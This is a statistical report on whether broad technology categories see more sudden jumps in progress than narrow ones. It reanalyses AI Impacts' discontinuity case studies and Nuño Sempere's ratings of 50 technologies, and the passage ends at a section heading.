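# Do broad technology categories produce more discontinuities than narrow ones?

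## What counts as a discontinuity, and what makes a category broad?

A technological discontinuity is a sudden advance that takes some measure of a technology far beyond where its earlier rate of progress would have put it. The atomic bomb is the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT, by weight, to about twice its strength. One of the bombs of 1945 was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. In contrast, no chess program was more than ten years ahead of the trend in the yearly ratings from 1984 to 2018. Both examples come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a collection of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of artificial intelligence.

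Forecasters collect such cases to find a base rate, the share of comparable cases in which an event occurred, which they use as a starting estimate for a new case. AI Impacts wanted one for AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also starts its discussion of sudden jumps from a base rate for discontinuities, then gives reasons why AI might differ from the technologies used to calculate it.

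The rate of discontinuities per technology depends on how technologies are divided into categories, and there is no natural way to divide them. Aviation and the hearing aid can each be one entry on a list, yet aviation includes engines, navigation and several quite different kinds of aircraft. In 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an estimate based on 50 technologies. A commenter pointed out that some entries were as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms, and that most broad categories might contain at least one discontinuity even if discontinuities are very rare. Testing that idea requires defining both "discontinuity" and "broad", which is harder than it looks.

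### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and gives its size in years: how early did the advance come? The researchers take the history of one metric, settle on a past rate of progress, and work out how many years at that rate the new gain represents. Then they subtract the years that actually went by. For a metric that grows by a fixed amount each year, the size is

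$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the old and new values, $t_0$ and $t_1$ their dates, and $r$ the past yearly gain. In the group's own example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress and they arrived in 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

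Because of the subtraction, AI Impacts does not count a jump, however large, that only makes up for a long stall. If there is no progress for a century and then all of that century's expected progress arrives at once, $D$ is zero.

A jump has to reach 10 years to count as "substantial" and 100 years to count as "large", so the example above falls just short of "large". The number of years depends on how slow the previous trend was as well as how big the advance was. A balloon that rose to 4,000 metres in 1784 counts as a jump of 1,032 years, while the pellets that reached 864,000 kilometres from Earth in 1957 count as only 35, because altitude records were rising fast by then. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), a study of electronic components, uses a different test. It counts an advance whenever the frontier of a capability rises by more than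 about 26 percent between one usable year of data and the next. A component that improved by a steady 30 percent a year would have an advance every year by that test, but no discontinuities by AI Impacts' test.

The size of a discontinuity then depends on the past rate of progress, and choosing that rate takes judgment. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow some other curve. When progress speeds up, the faster pace counts as the new trend only after two jumps in a row. The choice of curve can matter even in the toy example. Suppose the metric had been growing by a third of a percent a year, which at 600 units is the same 2 units. The rise to 800 would then equal about 86 years of progress, and the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to about 81.

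Sparse or noisy data can produce large values of $D$ that should surprise nobody, so one researcher also judged by eye whether each jump was a clear departure from a well-formed trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that pass "robust". Of 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and only 14 were both. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) offers a basis for a more formal test. It models the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with drift, meaning a steady trend plus random shocks that persist, and derives the distribution of forecast errors to expect at each distance into the future. A forecaster could then calculate how far out in that distribution a given departure lies. However, most of AI Impacts' metrics are not costs, and many have too few data points for this test.

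A discontinuity is a jump in level, which is different from a change in growth rate. Land speed records were rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, and shortly after the first jet-propelled car the rate rose to 164. Yet no car was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records. Jumps and changes in growth rate often occur together. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend in 1956, and the record's yearly gain rose from 16 miles per hour to 129. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found a sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that someone should check.

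Management scholars use "discontinuity" to mean something else. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, adopt Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson's 1986 definition of a discontinuity as an advance so great that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive". An invention might meet this definition after decades of smooth improvement, as long as older technologies can no longer compete with it. Ehrnberg (1995), in *On the Definition and Measurement of Technological Discontinuities*, reviewed this literature and complained of "great confusion" about what changes discontinuously. The review in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) found no statistically reliable jumps in performance, but AI Impacts didn't finish most of its case studies until 2019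 and 2020.

### The case of the Great Eastern

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* shows how much the measurement of a discontinuity can depend on the curve used. When it launched in 1858, it was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. Its owners never filled its holds and sold it after some years of losses, and it was then used to lay telegraph cable. It was not a discontinuity by Tushman and Anderson's standard, because it drove no older ships out of the trade.

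The *Great Eastern* was an enormous discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, at least on the usual assumptions. *Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in for the largest ships of all kinds, for which there was no long record available. This was reasonable because the largest ship in the world three years earlier, the liner *Persia*, was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in the warships' tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in displacement, the ship's weight.

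But the warships had not been growing exponentially. Their growth was itself accelerating, and a hyperbola fits it better, roughly

$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \cdot \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

with constants $c$ and $d$ such that the bottom of the fraction reaches zero in about 1869. At that date the formula predicts ships of unlimited size. On this curve the *Great Eastern* came only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure.

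That small number is not very reassuring, because the curve extended only about eleven years past 1858, so a ship of any size could not have scored much more. The curve also soon failed as a forecast, since on many measures nobody built a bigger ship for some forty years. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere measured the ship a third way, by how long its record lasted. Its length of 211 metres remained the record until 1899, 41 years later. All three methods put the *Great Eastern* past the 10-year threshold, but only one puts it past 100 years, so the choice of method determines whether it counts toward a base rate of "large" discontinuities.

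A commenter on Sempere's later post thought this sort of exercise was beside the point, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan. The question is fair, because progress that a few shipbuilders could have plotted as a steady trend can still surprise people who encounter the result all at once. A base rate of departures from trend doesn't measure that kind of surprise, so it needs supplementing when the surprise is what matters.

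### Events, trends, subfields and categories

Events, trends, subfields and categories are easy to confuse. An event is something that happened, such as the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. A trend is the history of one metric, such as the longest bridge span. A subfield is a distinct technology that can advance on its own, and a category is a named field that may contain several subfields. Balloons, artillery and rockets, for instance, have all held the altitude record, but they are separate subfields because each had its own engineers and advanced at its own pace.

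One event can cause discontinuities in many trends. The 1919 flight was a discontinuity both in the speed of passenger travel and in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean. A researcher could define any number of similar trends. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts lists cotton ginned per day, per worker per day, per worker adjusted for quality, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth, injuries to workers and more. Grace therefore prefers to count events when she wants an absolute number, and to use discontinuities in trends only as a fraction of the trends examined.

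The base rate for the same history depends on the unit chosen. AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32 percent. Those trends came from about 21 areas, such as structure heights or explosives, and counting Grace's list of events by area gives 9 of 21, or 43 percent. Three of those 9 areas concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, with passengers, messages or weapons. Merging them into one lowers the figure to 7 of 19, or 37 percent. None of these figures is a reliable rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But they do show that widening the units can raise or lower the rate, depending on whether the jumps were spread out or bunched together before the merger.

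### Three kinds of breadth

Breadth is most usefully defined as the number of distinct subfields in a category, and the rest of this report uses that definition by default. Robotics, for example, has many more subfields than condoms do. Deciding which subfields are distinct is difficult because almost any technology can be divided further.

People also call a technology broad when it serves many purposes. The transistor, for example, is a single kind of device used in radios, computers and telephones. Spaceflight is closer to the reverse, since it uses many separate technologies (engines, guidance, heat shields, life support) for comparatively few purposes. A jump in a general-purpose technology may well spread widely, but having many uses does not give the technology more places for a jump to begin.

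Breadth can also mean the level of measurement. AI Impacts sorted its metrics into technical (such as the energy of a particle accelerator), product (such as the height of the tallest building), industry (such as all the books a region produced) and societal (such as deaths from syphilis). Moving from technical towards societal metrics doesn't give a field more subfields, but the trend can look quite different. Although penicillin was a famous medical advance, American syphilis deaths show no discontinuity of even ten years from it.

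A category's level is different from whether its metric tracks a record or an average, though the two are easy to confuse. A record metric follows the best example, such as the highest altitude anyone has reached. An average metric combines all the parts of a field by weight, as total cost does. Most products can be far behind the leading edge. In the typical capability that M'Hamdi and Jeong examined in detail, only about 1.5 percent of the products on record came near the frontier. A new best component can therefore shift the record while barely changing the average.

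### What "more discontinuities" can mean

Suppose someone follows ten broad categories and ten narrow ones for a century. Each broad category has ten subfields, and each narrow one has only one. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| Measure | Broad categories | Narrow categories |
|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one discontinuity | 60% | 50% |
| Discontinuities per category | 1.2 | 0.6 |
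| Discontinuities per subfield per century | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Typical size | 20 years | 60 years |

Broad categories are slightly more likely than narrow ones to have any discontinuities, and they have twice as many each. But a given subfield within a broad category is only a fifth as likely to jump in a given year, and the jumps are a third of the size. Someone betting on whether a field will *ever* see a discontinuity needs the top row. An investor in one subfield needs the third row. Anyone worried about upheaval needs the last row as well, and also has to decide whether to measure size in the subfield or across the whole category.

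In real data, too, counting discontinuities can give a different result from counting the trends that have any. Grace reports that product metrics had about four times as many discontinuities as technical ones but were less than twice as likely to have any, because the discontinuities were concentrated in the same trends.

Even if broad and narrow categories clearly differed on one of these measures, breadth might not be the cause. Age might be a confounder, a factor that influences both breadth and discontinuities, because an older field has had more time to branch into subfields and more years in which discontinuities could occur. Funding might be a mediator, a factor through which breadth acts, if investors fund a field because it is broad and the money then produces discontinuities. An analyst estimating the effect of breadth should adjust for confounders but not mediators, because adjusting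 for a mediator would remove part of that effect.

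## What did a direct comparison of 50 technologies find?

Sempere compared broad and narrow technologies directly in October 2020, in reply to the comment on his estimate. He found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each group. Medium ones were more common in the broad group, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be luck. Nobody seems to have published another comparison.

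### Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

Sempere wanted a base rate of discontinuities for technology in general. He couldn't get one from AI Impacts' cases, which were hand-picked, and the group had even offered bounties for discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), last updated in December 2020, lists ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities and 53 that caused smaller or less robust ones, but calculating a rate also requires counting the technologies that had none.

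Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He expected the list to be close to a random sample, since its editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities, though it was perhaps tilted towards famous technologies and the English-speaking world. For each technology he read the Wikipedia entry, and sometimes a little more, and judged whether there had plausibly been a discontinuity. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated 12 of the 32 plausible discontinuities as big, 9 as medium and 11 as small. This gave him a first estimate that 24 percent of technologies (12 of the 50) have a big discontinuity at some point in their history.

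The size ratings are impressions and don't correspond to any number of years. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, gave a short reason for each rating, but the reasons differ in kind. He rated aviation big because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", and radar big because wartime development was extremely fast. He rated polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, big because he thought the invention itself was the discontinuity. He rated glass only medium, although his notes describe a 1905 bottle-blowing machine that cut the cost of 144 bottles from \$1.80 to 10 or 12 cents. He gave no figure for radar, so it isn't obvious that its jump was bigger than a fifteenfold fall in cost.

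Sempere included technologies without good data because he wanted his base rate to cover discontinuities that nobody had measured. The drawback is that nobody else can recompute his ratings. He also suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many of them.

### What AI Impacts' 32 percent is a percentage of

The comment came from a researcher at AI Impacts, who pointed out that Sempere's 24 percent and AI Impacts' 32 percent belong to different stages of a single selection process. The stages go roughly like this:

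1. Start with all technologies.
2. Keep those that somebody has suggested might be discontinuous.
3. Keep those that still look promising after some brief research.
4. Collect data, and keep those with more than ten years of unexpected progress.
5. Keep those with a discontinuity that is particularly large and doesn't depend much on the method of calculation.

The 32 percent is the share of stage 3 cases that reached stage 5. Sempere's estimate was closer to the share of all technologies that would reach stage 3. Estimating the share of all technologies with a large, robust discontinuity therefore requires multiplying the two. Sempere had already done a version of this in his post. He guessed that about a third of his 12 big discontinuities would prove large and robust if properly investigated, which gave him 4 technologies in 50, or 8 percent.

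The researcher could check that guess against the 8 of the 50 technologies that AI Impacts had studied. Sempere had rated seven of them big and the other a medium-sized "maybe". AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Leaving out the "maybe" gives 3 out of 7, or 43 percent (the researcher wrote 42). At that rate, about 10 percent of all technologies would have a large, robust discontinuity, instead of 8 percent.

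Sempere was reassured by the overlap. He calculated that if the true rate were 32 percent, the chance of finding exactly two discontinuities in eight cases would be 28 percent and the chance of finding exactly three would be 27 percent, so a result of three was about what one should expect. That's right, but many other rates would also make three unsurprising, since an exact 95 percent confidence interval for 3 out of 8 runs from 9 percent to 76 percent. The check is also not fully independent, because AI Impacts' findings on these eight technologies presumably went into the 32 percent.

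The overlap is more informative about Sempere's ratings. AI Impacts confirmed a discontinuity in fewer than half of the technologies it had studied that he rated big. He might have answered that AI Impacts was too strict, because he thought its "robust" requirement excluded real discontinuities with poor or ambiguous data. His example was the fall in book prices after the European printing press, which AI Impacts didn't count as large and robust. The 8 percent and 10 percent figures could also be too low, because they include no large, robust discontinuities from the 38 technologies he rated below big, and nobody checked more than one of those.

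### The objection about breadth, and Sempere's reply

All of these percentages are rates per category, and a category counts as discontinuous if *anything* in it was. That was the point of the researcher's remark about robotics and condoms. If a typical category held ten technologies that advanced independently, for example, a rate of 10 percent per category would mean only about 1 percent per technology.

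The researcher mainly argued that the base rate for an individual technology should be lower, and hadn't shown that broad categories have discontinuities more often. Sempere called the idea that they do an interesting hypothesis and checked it against his data. He warned that other factors could distort the comparison, such as the talent and money that broad fields attract and the difficulty of improving a large field by a given percentage.

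Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, marked 21 of the technologies as broad and 29 as not broad. The document is dated five days after the original ratings. He asked whether each technology had "more than one broad subcategory" and combined the answer with his intuition about whether the field felt broad. This is close to counting subfields, but he didn't count any. Because the rule defines broad categories by their broad subcategories, the labels depend mostly on intuition.

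| Largest plausible discontinuity | Broad categories (21) | Narrow categories (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 5 (24%): aviation, nuclear, petroleum, printing, aluminium | 7 (24%): polymerase chain reaction, spaceflight, rockets, radar, radio, automobile, transistor |
| Medium | 6 (29%): cryptography, glass, rail transport, water supply and sanitation, automation, timekeeping | 3 (10%): steam engine, television, diesel car |
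| Small | 3 (14%): furniture, robotics, wind power | 8 (28%): cycling, candle making, sound recording, submarines, battery, multitrack recording, paper, telescope |
| None | 7 (33%): ceramics, film, photography, artificial life, bladed weapons, perpetual motion machines, nanotechnology | 11 (38%): motorcycle, oscilloscope, portable gas stove, roller coaster, calendars, chromatography, condoms, hearing aids, telephone, internal combustion engine, manufactured fuel gases |

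(When Sempere split the data he swapped the ratings of the diesel car and the transistor, apparently by accident. The table uses his original ratings. Both technologies are narrow, so the counts are the same either way.)

Sempere concluded that breadth had no effect on big discontinuities but a noticeable one on medium discontinuities, which he thought was somewhat consistent with the hypothesis. The table supports an even more cautious reading, because broad categories have more medium discontinuities but fewer small ones, and the two differences nearly cancel. Counting discontinuities of any size, 14 of the 21 broad categories had one (67 percent), as did 18 of the 29 narrow ones (62 percent). On Sempere's ratings, most broad categories contain a discontinuity, as the researcher expected, but so do most narrow ones.

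The expectation fails for big discontinuities. Only 5 of the 21 broad categories had one, and the upper end of an exact 95 percent confidence interval is 47 percent, which is still less than half. This doesn't refute the researcher, who said only that most broad categories might contain a discontinuity, without saying how big.

### Could the differences be luck?

Sempere didn't test whether chance alone could explain the differences in his table. The test below is this report's own and uses only his counts.

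Take big discontinuities first. The two rates are both 24 percent to the nearest point, and the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between them is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{21} + \frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{29}} \approx 0.24$$

or 24 percentage points in either direction. In other words, if narrow categories have a big discontinuity 24 percent of the time, broad ones might have one 48 percent of the time or almost never, and either would be compatible with the data. So it would be a mistake to read the two matching figures as evidence that breadth makes no difference. They do count against a very large effect. If breadth tripled the rate to 72 percent, about 15 of the 21 broad categories should have had a big discontinuity, and Sempere found 5.

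For medium discontinuities, the gap between 29 percent and 10 percent looks more promising. Fisher's exact test, a standard check when counts are small, gives the probability that chance would produce a split at least as unlikely as the real one, in which six of the nine technologies with medium discontinuities were broad. If those nine were scattered at random among the 50 technologies, six or more would land in the broad group of 21 about 10 percent of the time. One or none, which would be at least as surprising in the other direction, would land there about 4 percent of the time. Together these give a p-value of 0.14, and researchers usually want one below 0.05 before they call a difference significant.

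The same test works for other ways of dividing up the ratings:

| Outcome | Broad | Narrow | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 5 of 21 (24%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 1.00 |
| Medium | 6 of 21 (29%) | 3 of 29 (10%) | 0.14 |
| Medium or big | 11 of 21 (52%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 0.25 |
| Any size | 14 of 21 (67%) | 18 of 29 (62%) | 0.77 |
| Sempere answered "yes" rather than "maybe" or "probably not" | 9 of 21 (43%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 0.57 |

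None of these is significant. The 0.14 also somewhat overstates the evidence for a difference, since medium discontinuities draw attention because they are the most uneven of the four sizes. A chi-squared test of all four sizes together gives a p-value of about 0.35.

I would put the most weight on "medium or big", because it doesn't depend on where Sempere drew the line between medium and big, and it excludes the jumps he thought were small. Broad categories are 18 points ahead, the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 10 points behind to 45 points ahead.

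The whole pattern could also come from three judgement calls made by reading Wikipedia. If Sempere had called three of the six medium discontinuities in broad categories small instead, the rates for medium discontinuities would have been 14 percent in broad categories and 10 percent in narrow ones, and the rates for small discontinuities would have been 29 percent and 28 percent.

### How many technologies would be enough?

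A proper test would need a lot more than 50 technologies. Suppose narrow categories have a big discontinuity 24 percent of the time, and a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of getting a significant result if the rate for broad ones is really different. With equal groups, the number of categories needed in each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

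where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates, 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of success. If breadth doubles the rate, from 24 to 48 percent, that means about 60 categories in each group. If breadth only raises it by half, to 36 percent, it means about 225 in each, or 450 in all.

Sempere compared groups of 21 and 29 technologies. Even if breadth doubled the rate of big discontinuities, groups of that size would show a statistically significant difference less than half the time.

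The formula also assumes that the categories are independent, and some of Sempere's clearly aren't. According to Sempere, the big discontinuity in radio was a fall in price when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and the big discontinuity in transistors was the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible. He dated both to 1957. Spaceflight and rockets are also separate entries, although it's hard to imagine spaceflight without rockets. Related entries carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the real margins of error are probably wider than the calculated ones.

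This makes it harder to enlarge the sample. Sempere suggested a similar exercise using the history of computing, which would provide many more technologies. But many of them would depend on the same few advances in chips, so counting each as a separate case would make the p-value too small.

### What one rater could have missed

A larger sample wouldn't fix the problems with the ratings. Sempere did all of them himself, and when he decided which categories were broad, he already knew which ones had discontinuities and what the hypothesis predicted. There is no sign that he skewed the results deliberately, and doing so is unlikely to have produced a null result for big discontinuities. But he judged breadth partly by feel, and a field may feel broader because it had a famous breakthrough. He also classed aluminium as broad and spaceflight as narrow, and others would have drawn the line differently.

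Sempere also knew some of the technologies better than others. He wrote that chromatography (a family of methods for separating mixtures) and bladed weapons were "pretty unknown" to him, that he was unfamiliar with automation, and that he had a particularly poor sense of how good oscilloscopes had been at different dates. He rated three of these four "probably not". He added that any of the new types of chromatography could have been a discontinuity, and said much the same about the many advances in oscilloscopes over the last century. Some of the 18 technologies for which he found no discontinuity may therefore have had one that he didn't know enough to find.

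I suspect a quick reading misses jumps inside broad categories more often than inside narrow ones. An encyclopedia article on hearing aids can cover most of their history, while one on cryptography has to skip a lot. Sempere credited cryptography with a medium discontinuity for the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break as long as the key is random, secret and never reused. In a later online discussion of his ratings, someone else named a different discontinuity, the 1976 invention of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers communicate securely over a line that others are monitoring. Before then, it wasn't clear that this was possible. If a quick reading does miss more jumps inside broad categories, Sempere's comparison would understate the effect of breadth.

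Two of the broad categories had little chance of a discontinuity. Perpetual motion machines don't work, and Sempere wrote that nanotechnology "hasn't even gotten started". Without those two, the share of broad categories with a medium or big discontinuity rises from 52 percent to 58 percent, and the p-value for the difference falls from 0.25 to 0.14.

More important for the hypothesis, Sempere gave each category a single size, however many discontinuities it had. His notes often mention several candidates. For rockets he listed spin-stabilised rockets, a nozzle that raised efficiency from 2 to 64 percent, and Germany's V-2. For nuclear technology he listed the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and for timekeeping, cheaper clocks in the industrial revolution, then quartz clocks, then atomic ones. Nuclear technology and timekeeping are broad on his list and rockets are narrow, so the notes don't suggest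 an obvious pattern, but he wasn't trying to make a complete count. Because a broad category with five big discontinuities would look the same in his data as a narrow one with one, the data can only help show whether a category ever had a discontinuity, not whether broad categories have more of them.

For each technology that had a big discontinuity, Sempere recorded the year of the first one and how long it took to arrive, counting from the technology's beginnings or from 1750, whichever was later. Excluding printing, which had its discontinuity in about 1450, the average wait was 88 years. It was 105 years for the four remaining broad categories and 79 years for the seven narrow ones. If broad fields get more chances each year, we would expect their waits to be shorter. However, the four broad waits range from 31 years for nuclear technology to 152 for aviation, so their average is very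 weak evidence.

### A partial second opinion

The AI Impacts researcher liked the idea of having several people do the same kind of investigation to see whether their results agreed, and suggested spot checks. Sempere had considered pooling many people's ratings. Neither seems to have happened, and nobody appears to have rated the 50 technologies or split them by breadth again.

The closest thing to a second rater is a participant in that later discussion who went through all twelve big discontinuities. This person thought 24 percent was a reasonable figure overall but doubted several of the cases, while admitting to knowing very little about most of them. With petroleum, it wasn't clear what was supposed to have jumped, other than the amount people used. Wartime radar looked like more effort producing more progress. Radio looked like frequent innovations that added up to very fast but fairly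 continuous improvement. The MOSFET was slower and less reliable than existing transistors at first, and took decades of further work to show its advantages. Another participant added that the amount of computation a dollar could buy had been growing at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention.

Three of the four doubtful cases are narrow. If none of the four counts as a big discontinuity, the tie becomes a small lead for broad categories, with big discontinuities in 4 of the 21 broad categories (19 percent) and 4 of the 29 narrow ones (14 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). The critic only looked for false positives among the big ratings. A second rater who also went through the other 38 technologies, without knowing Sempere's ratings, might find enough missed discontinuities to change the comparison in either direction.

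## Why might a broad category see more discontinuities?

A broad category may have more discontinuities simply because it contains more technologies, any of which might have one. That was the reasoning behind the remark about robotics and condoms. Broad fields may also offer inventors a wider variety of ideas to combine. The first mechanism is easy to write as a formula, and its predictions are strong enough to test with as few as 50 technologies.

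### The counting argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A category counts as discontinuous if any of its subfields has a discontinuity.
2. Broad categories have more subfields than narrow ones.
3. A subfield of a broad category is as likely to jump as a subfield of a narrow one.
4. Subfields jump independently of each other.

The first two are matters of definition. The third and fourth are claims about the world, and either could be false.

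If each of $n$ subfields has a chance $p$ of jumping over some period, the chance that none of them jumps is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one jump is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5 percent, breadth makes a large difference:

| Subfields | Chance of at least one jump | Expected number of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |

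The expected number of discontinuities rises in proportion to $n$, but the chance of at least one levels off as it approaches 100 percent. A category with 100 such subfields would be more than 99 percent likely to contain a discontinuity, so a forecaster would learn almost nothing from finding out that it had one.

Watching more trends raises the chance of seeing a discontinuity, just as watching for longer does. In AI Impacts' case studies, the average trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per year. At that rate, one trend has about a 10 percent chance of having one in a century, and a group of ten independent trends has about a 63 percent chance of at least one. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to have discontinuities. The 0.001 is also an average of each trend's own rate, so a short trend counts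 for as much as a long one. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a rate of only about 0.0002, which lowers the two chances to 2 percent and 18 percent. The pooled rate is probably too low, because it includes thousands of early years with poor data. At either rate, a group of ten trends is several times as likely as a single trend to have a large, robust discontinuity in a century.

A forecaster can invert the formula to get a base rate for a single technology. Suppose 24 percent of categories have a big discontinuity, as on Sempere's list. If a typical category has five independent subfields, the chance for each is $1 - 0.76^{1/5}$, or about 5 percent. If it has ten, the chance is under 3 percent.

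### Testing the simple version

The formula also predicts how far apart broad and narrow categories should be. Let $P$ be the chance that a narrow category has a big discontinuity, and suppose that a broad category has $m$ times as many subfields. A broad category without a discontinuity is then as unlikely as $m$ narrow ones in a row without any, so its chance of having at least one is

$$1 - (1-P)^m$$

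This holds however many subfields the narrow category has.

Big discontinuities turned up in 24 percent of the narrow categories. If broad categories have five times as many subfields, about 75 percent of them should have had one, or roughly 16 of the 21 broad categories. Only 5 did, which is also 24 percent. A quick reading may well miss jumps inside broad categories, but Sempere would have had to miss or underrate big discontinuities in 11 of the other 16 to account for the difference.

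The narrow rate is also uncertain. Seven cases in 29 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 10 percent, which would reduce the prediction for broad categories to 41 percent. That is still well above the observed 24 percent, although a group of 21 would have five or fewer cases about 8 percent of the time. But this explanation requires chance to have produced both unusually many big discontinuities in the narrow group and unusually few in the broad one. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit with and without the assumption, accounts for both groups together. It gives a p-value of about 0.006 for $m = 5$, and below 0.05 for any $m$ above about 3.

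The dataset is too small to detect a doubling of the rate, but a fivefold difference in subfields predicts much more than a doubling.

Including smaller jumps helps the argument a little. The broad categories behaved as if they had 1.8 times as many independent subfields as the narrow ones if medium discontinuities count as well as big ones, and 1.1 times as many if discontinuities of any size count. These ratios are rough, but few people would guess that aviation has only 1.8 times as many subfields as the hearing aid. So unless the ratings are badly wrong, the subfields of broad categories either don't jump independently or are less likely to produce a jump that counts.

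### Subfields that jump together

Subfields of one category often use the same components, materials and science. A better engine can improve several kinds of aircraft at once, and in that case the extra subfields don't provide extra chances for a discontinuity.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share $s$ of each subfield's jumps come from causes that affect every subfield in the category together, and that the rest come from causes of its own. The shared causes get only one chance to act, however many subfields there are, so the category behaves as if the number of independent subfields were

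$$n_{\text{eff}} = s + (1-s)\,n$$

Take ten subfields with a 5 percent chance each, and let half of their jumps be shared. The effective number of subfields is then 5.5, and the chance of at least one jump falls from 40 percent to 25 percent. The expected number of subfield jumps is still 0.5, because shared causes are rarer but produce ten jumps at a time. Correlation therefore weakens the claim that broad categories are more likely to have *any* discontinuity, but not the claim that they have more on average. (Someone who counts events instead of jumps would see the average fall as well.)

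If narrow categories have one subfield and broad ones have five, at least about half of the jumps would have to be shared between subfields for the argument to fit the ratings. With half shared, a broad category has effectively three subfields, which is about the most the data allow. Broad and narrow categories would tie exactly only if all of the jumps were shared.

Even separate categories certainly share some causes of discontinuities. Sempere mentions the industrial revolution or industrialisation in his notes on seven technologies: glass, candles, paper, furniture, clocks, railways and water supply. He describes automation as a field that "generates discontinuities in other fields", and his big discontinuity for the automobile is Ford's automated production. If technologies as different as candles and railways can have a common cause, two kinds of aircraft surely can.

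The measured trends show a similar pattern, and the 1919 Atlantic flight was not the only event to cause more than one discontinuity. According to AI Impacts, 63 events caused the 88 substantial discontinuities, and 10 events caused the 14 that were both large and robust, which is about 1.4 discontinuities per event in each case. Using that ratio to correct for breadth would be a mistake. It is raised by trends that are nearly the same measurement (the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead among all structures and also among freestanding ones), and lowered because most of the other trends come from areas with little in common.

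Patents offer evidence from many more technologies. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), a review, describes an analysis of 1.8 million US patents from 1975 to 2004 that measured how strongly ideas flowed between subcategories of technology. Earlier developments in related subcategories strongly predicted later innovation, which makes it very hard to believe that subfields are fully independent. However, the finding concerns ordinary patents rather than sudden jumps, and an advance that takes years to spread might cause a jump in one subfield and only steady improvement in the next.

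Complete sharing is just as hard to believe, since the jet engine transformed fighters and airliners but did little for balloons. Correlation can probably explain part of the gap between the prediction and the ratings, but I doubt it can explain all of it.

Subfields of a category might also be similarly prone to jumps, even if no single event affects them all. Suppose that in half of all categories each subfield has a 10 percent chance of a discontinuity, and in the other half subfields never jump. The average chance is still 5 percent, but only 33 percent of categories with ten subfields would have a discontinuity, instead of 40 percent. AI Impacts' data shows signs of such differences. If its 88 discontinuities had fallen at random on the 38 trends, only about four trends should have had none, but 18 did. The 14 large, robust discontinuities don't show this pattern. Scattered at random,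 they should have landed on about 12 trends, and they did land on 12. With so few cases, and trends of such different lengths, that match may be a coincidence.

### Big compared with what?

The counting argument could also still hold if "big" meant big relative to the whole category. Sempere may have held a breakthrough in aviation to a higher standard than one in candle making. The researcher who raised the objection about breadth similarly thought that most of the candidate discontinuities had substantially changed a field, and that fewer had advanced only a small part of one.

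If so, the third premise fails for the ratings even if it holds for the technologies. A subfield of a broad category might jump as often as a narrow category does, but most of its jumps would be too small, relative to the whole field, for anyone to call them big. For broad and narrow categories to tie at 24 percent, each subfield in a five-part category would then need about a 5 percent chance of a jump that counts, compared with 24 percent for the single subfield of a narrow category. We can't tell from the ratings whether this is the explanation or whether subfields of broad categories really do jump less often.

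The two explanations have different consequences for a forecaster. If subfields share most of their jumps, a broad category offers few extra chances of disruption. If they jump independently but the ratings include only field-wide changes, a broad category may contain many discontinuities that matter a great deal to people who work in one part of it.

### New combinations

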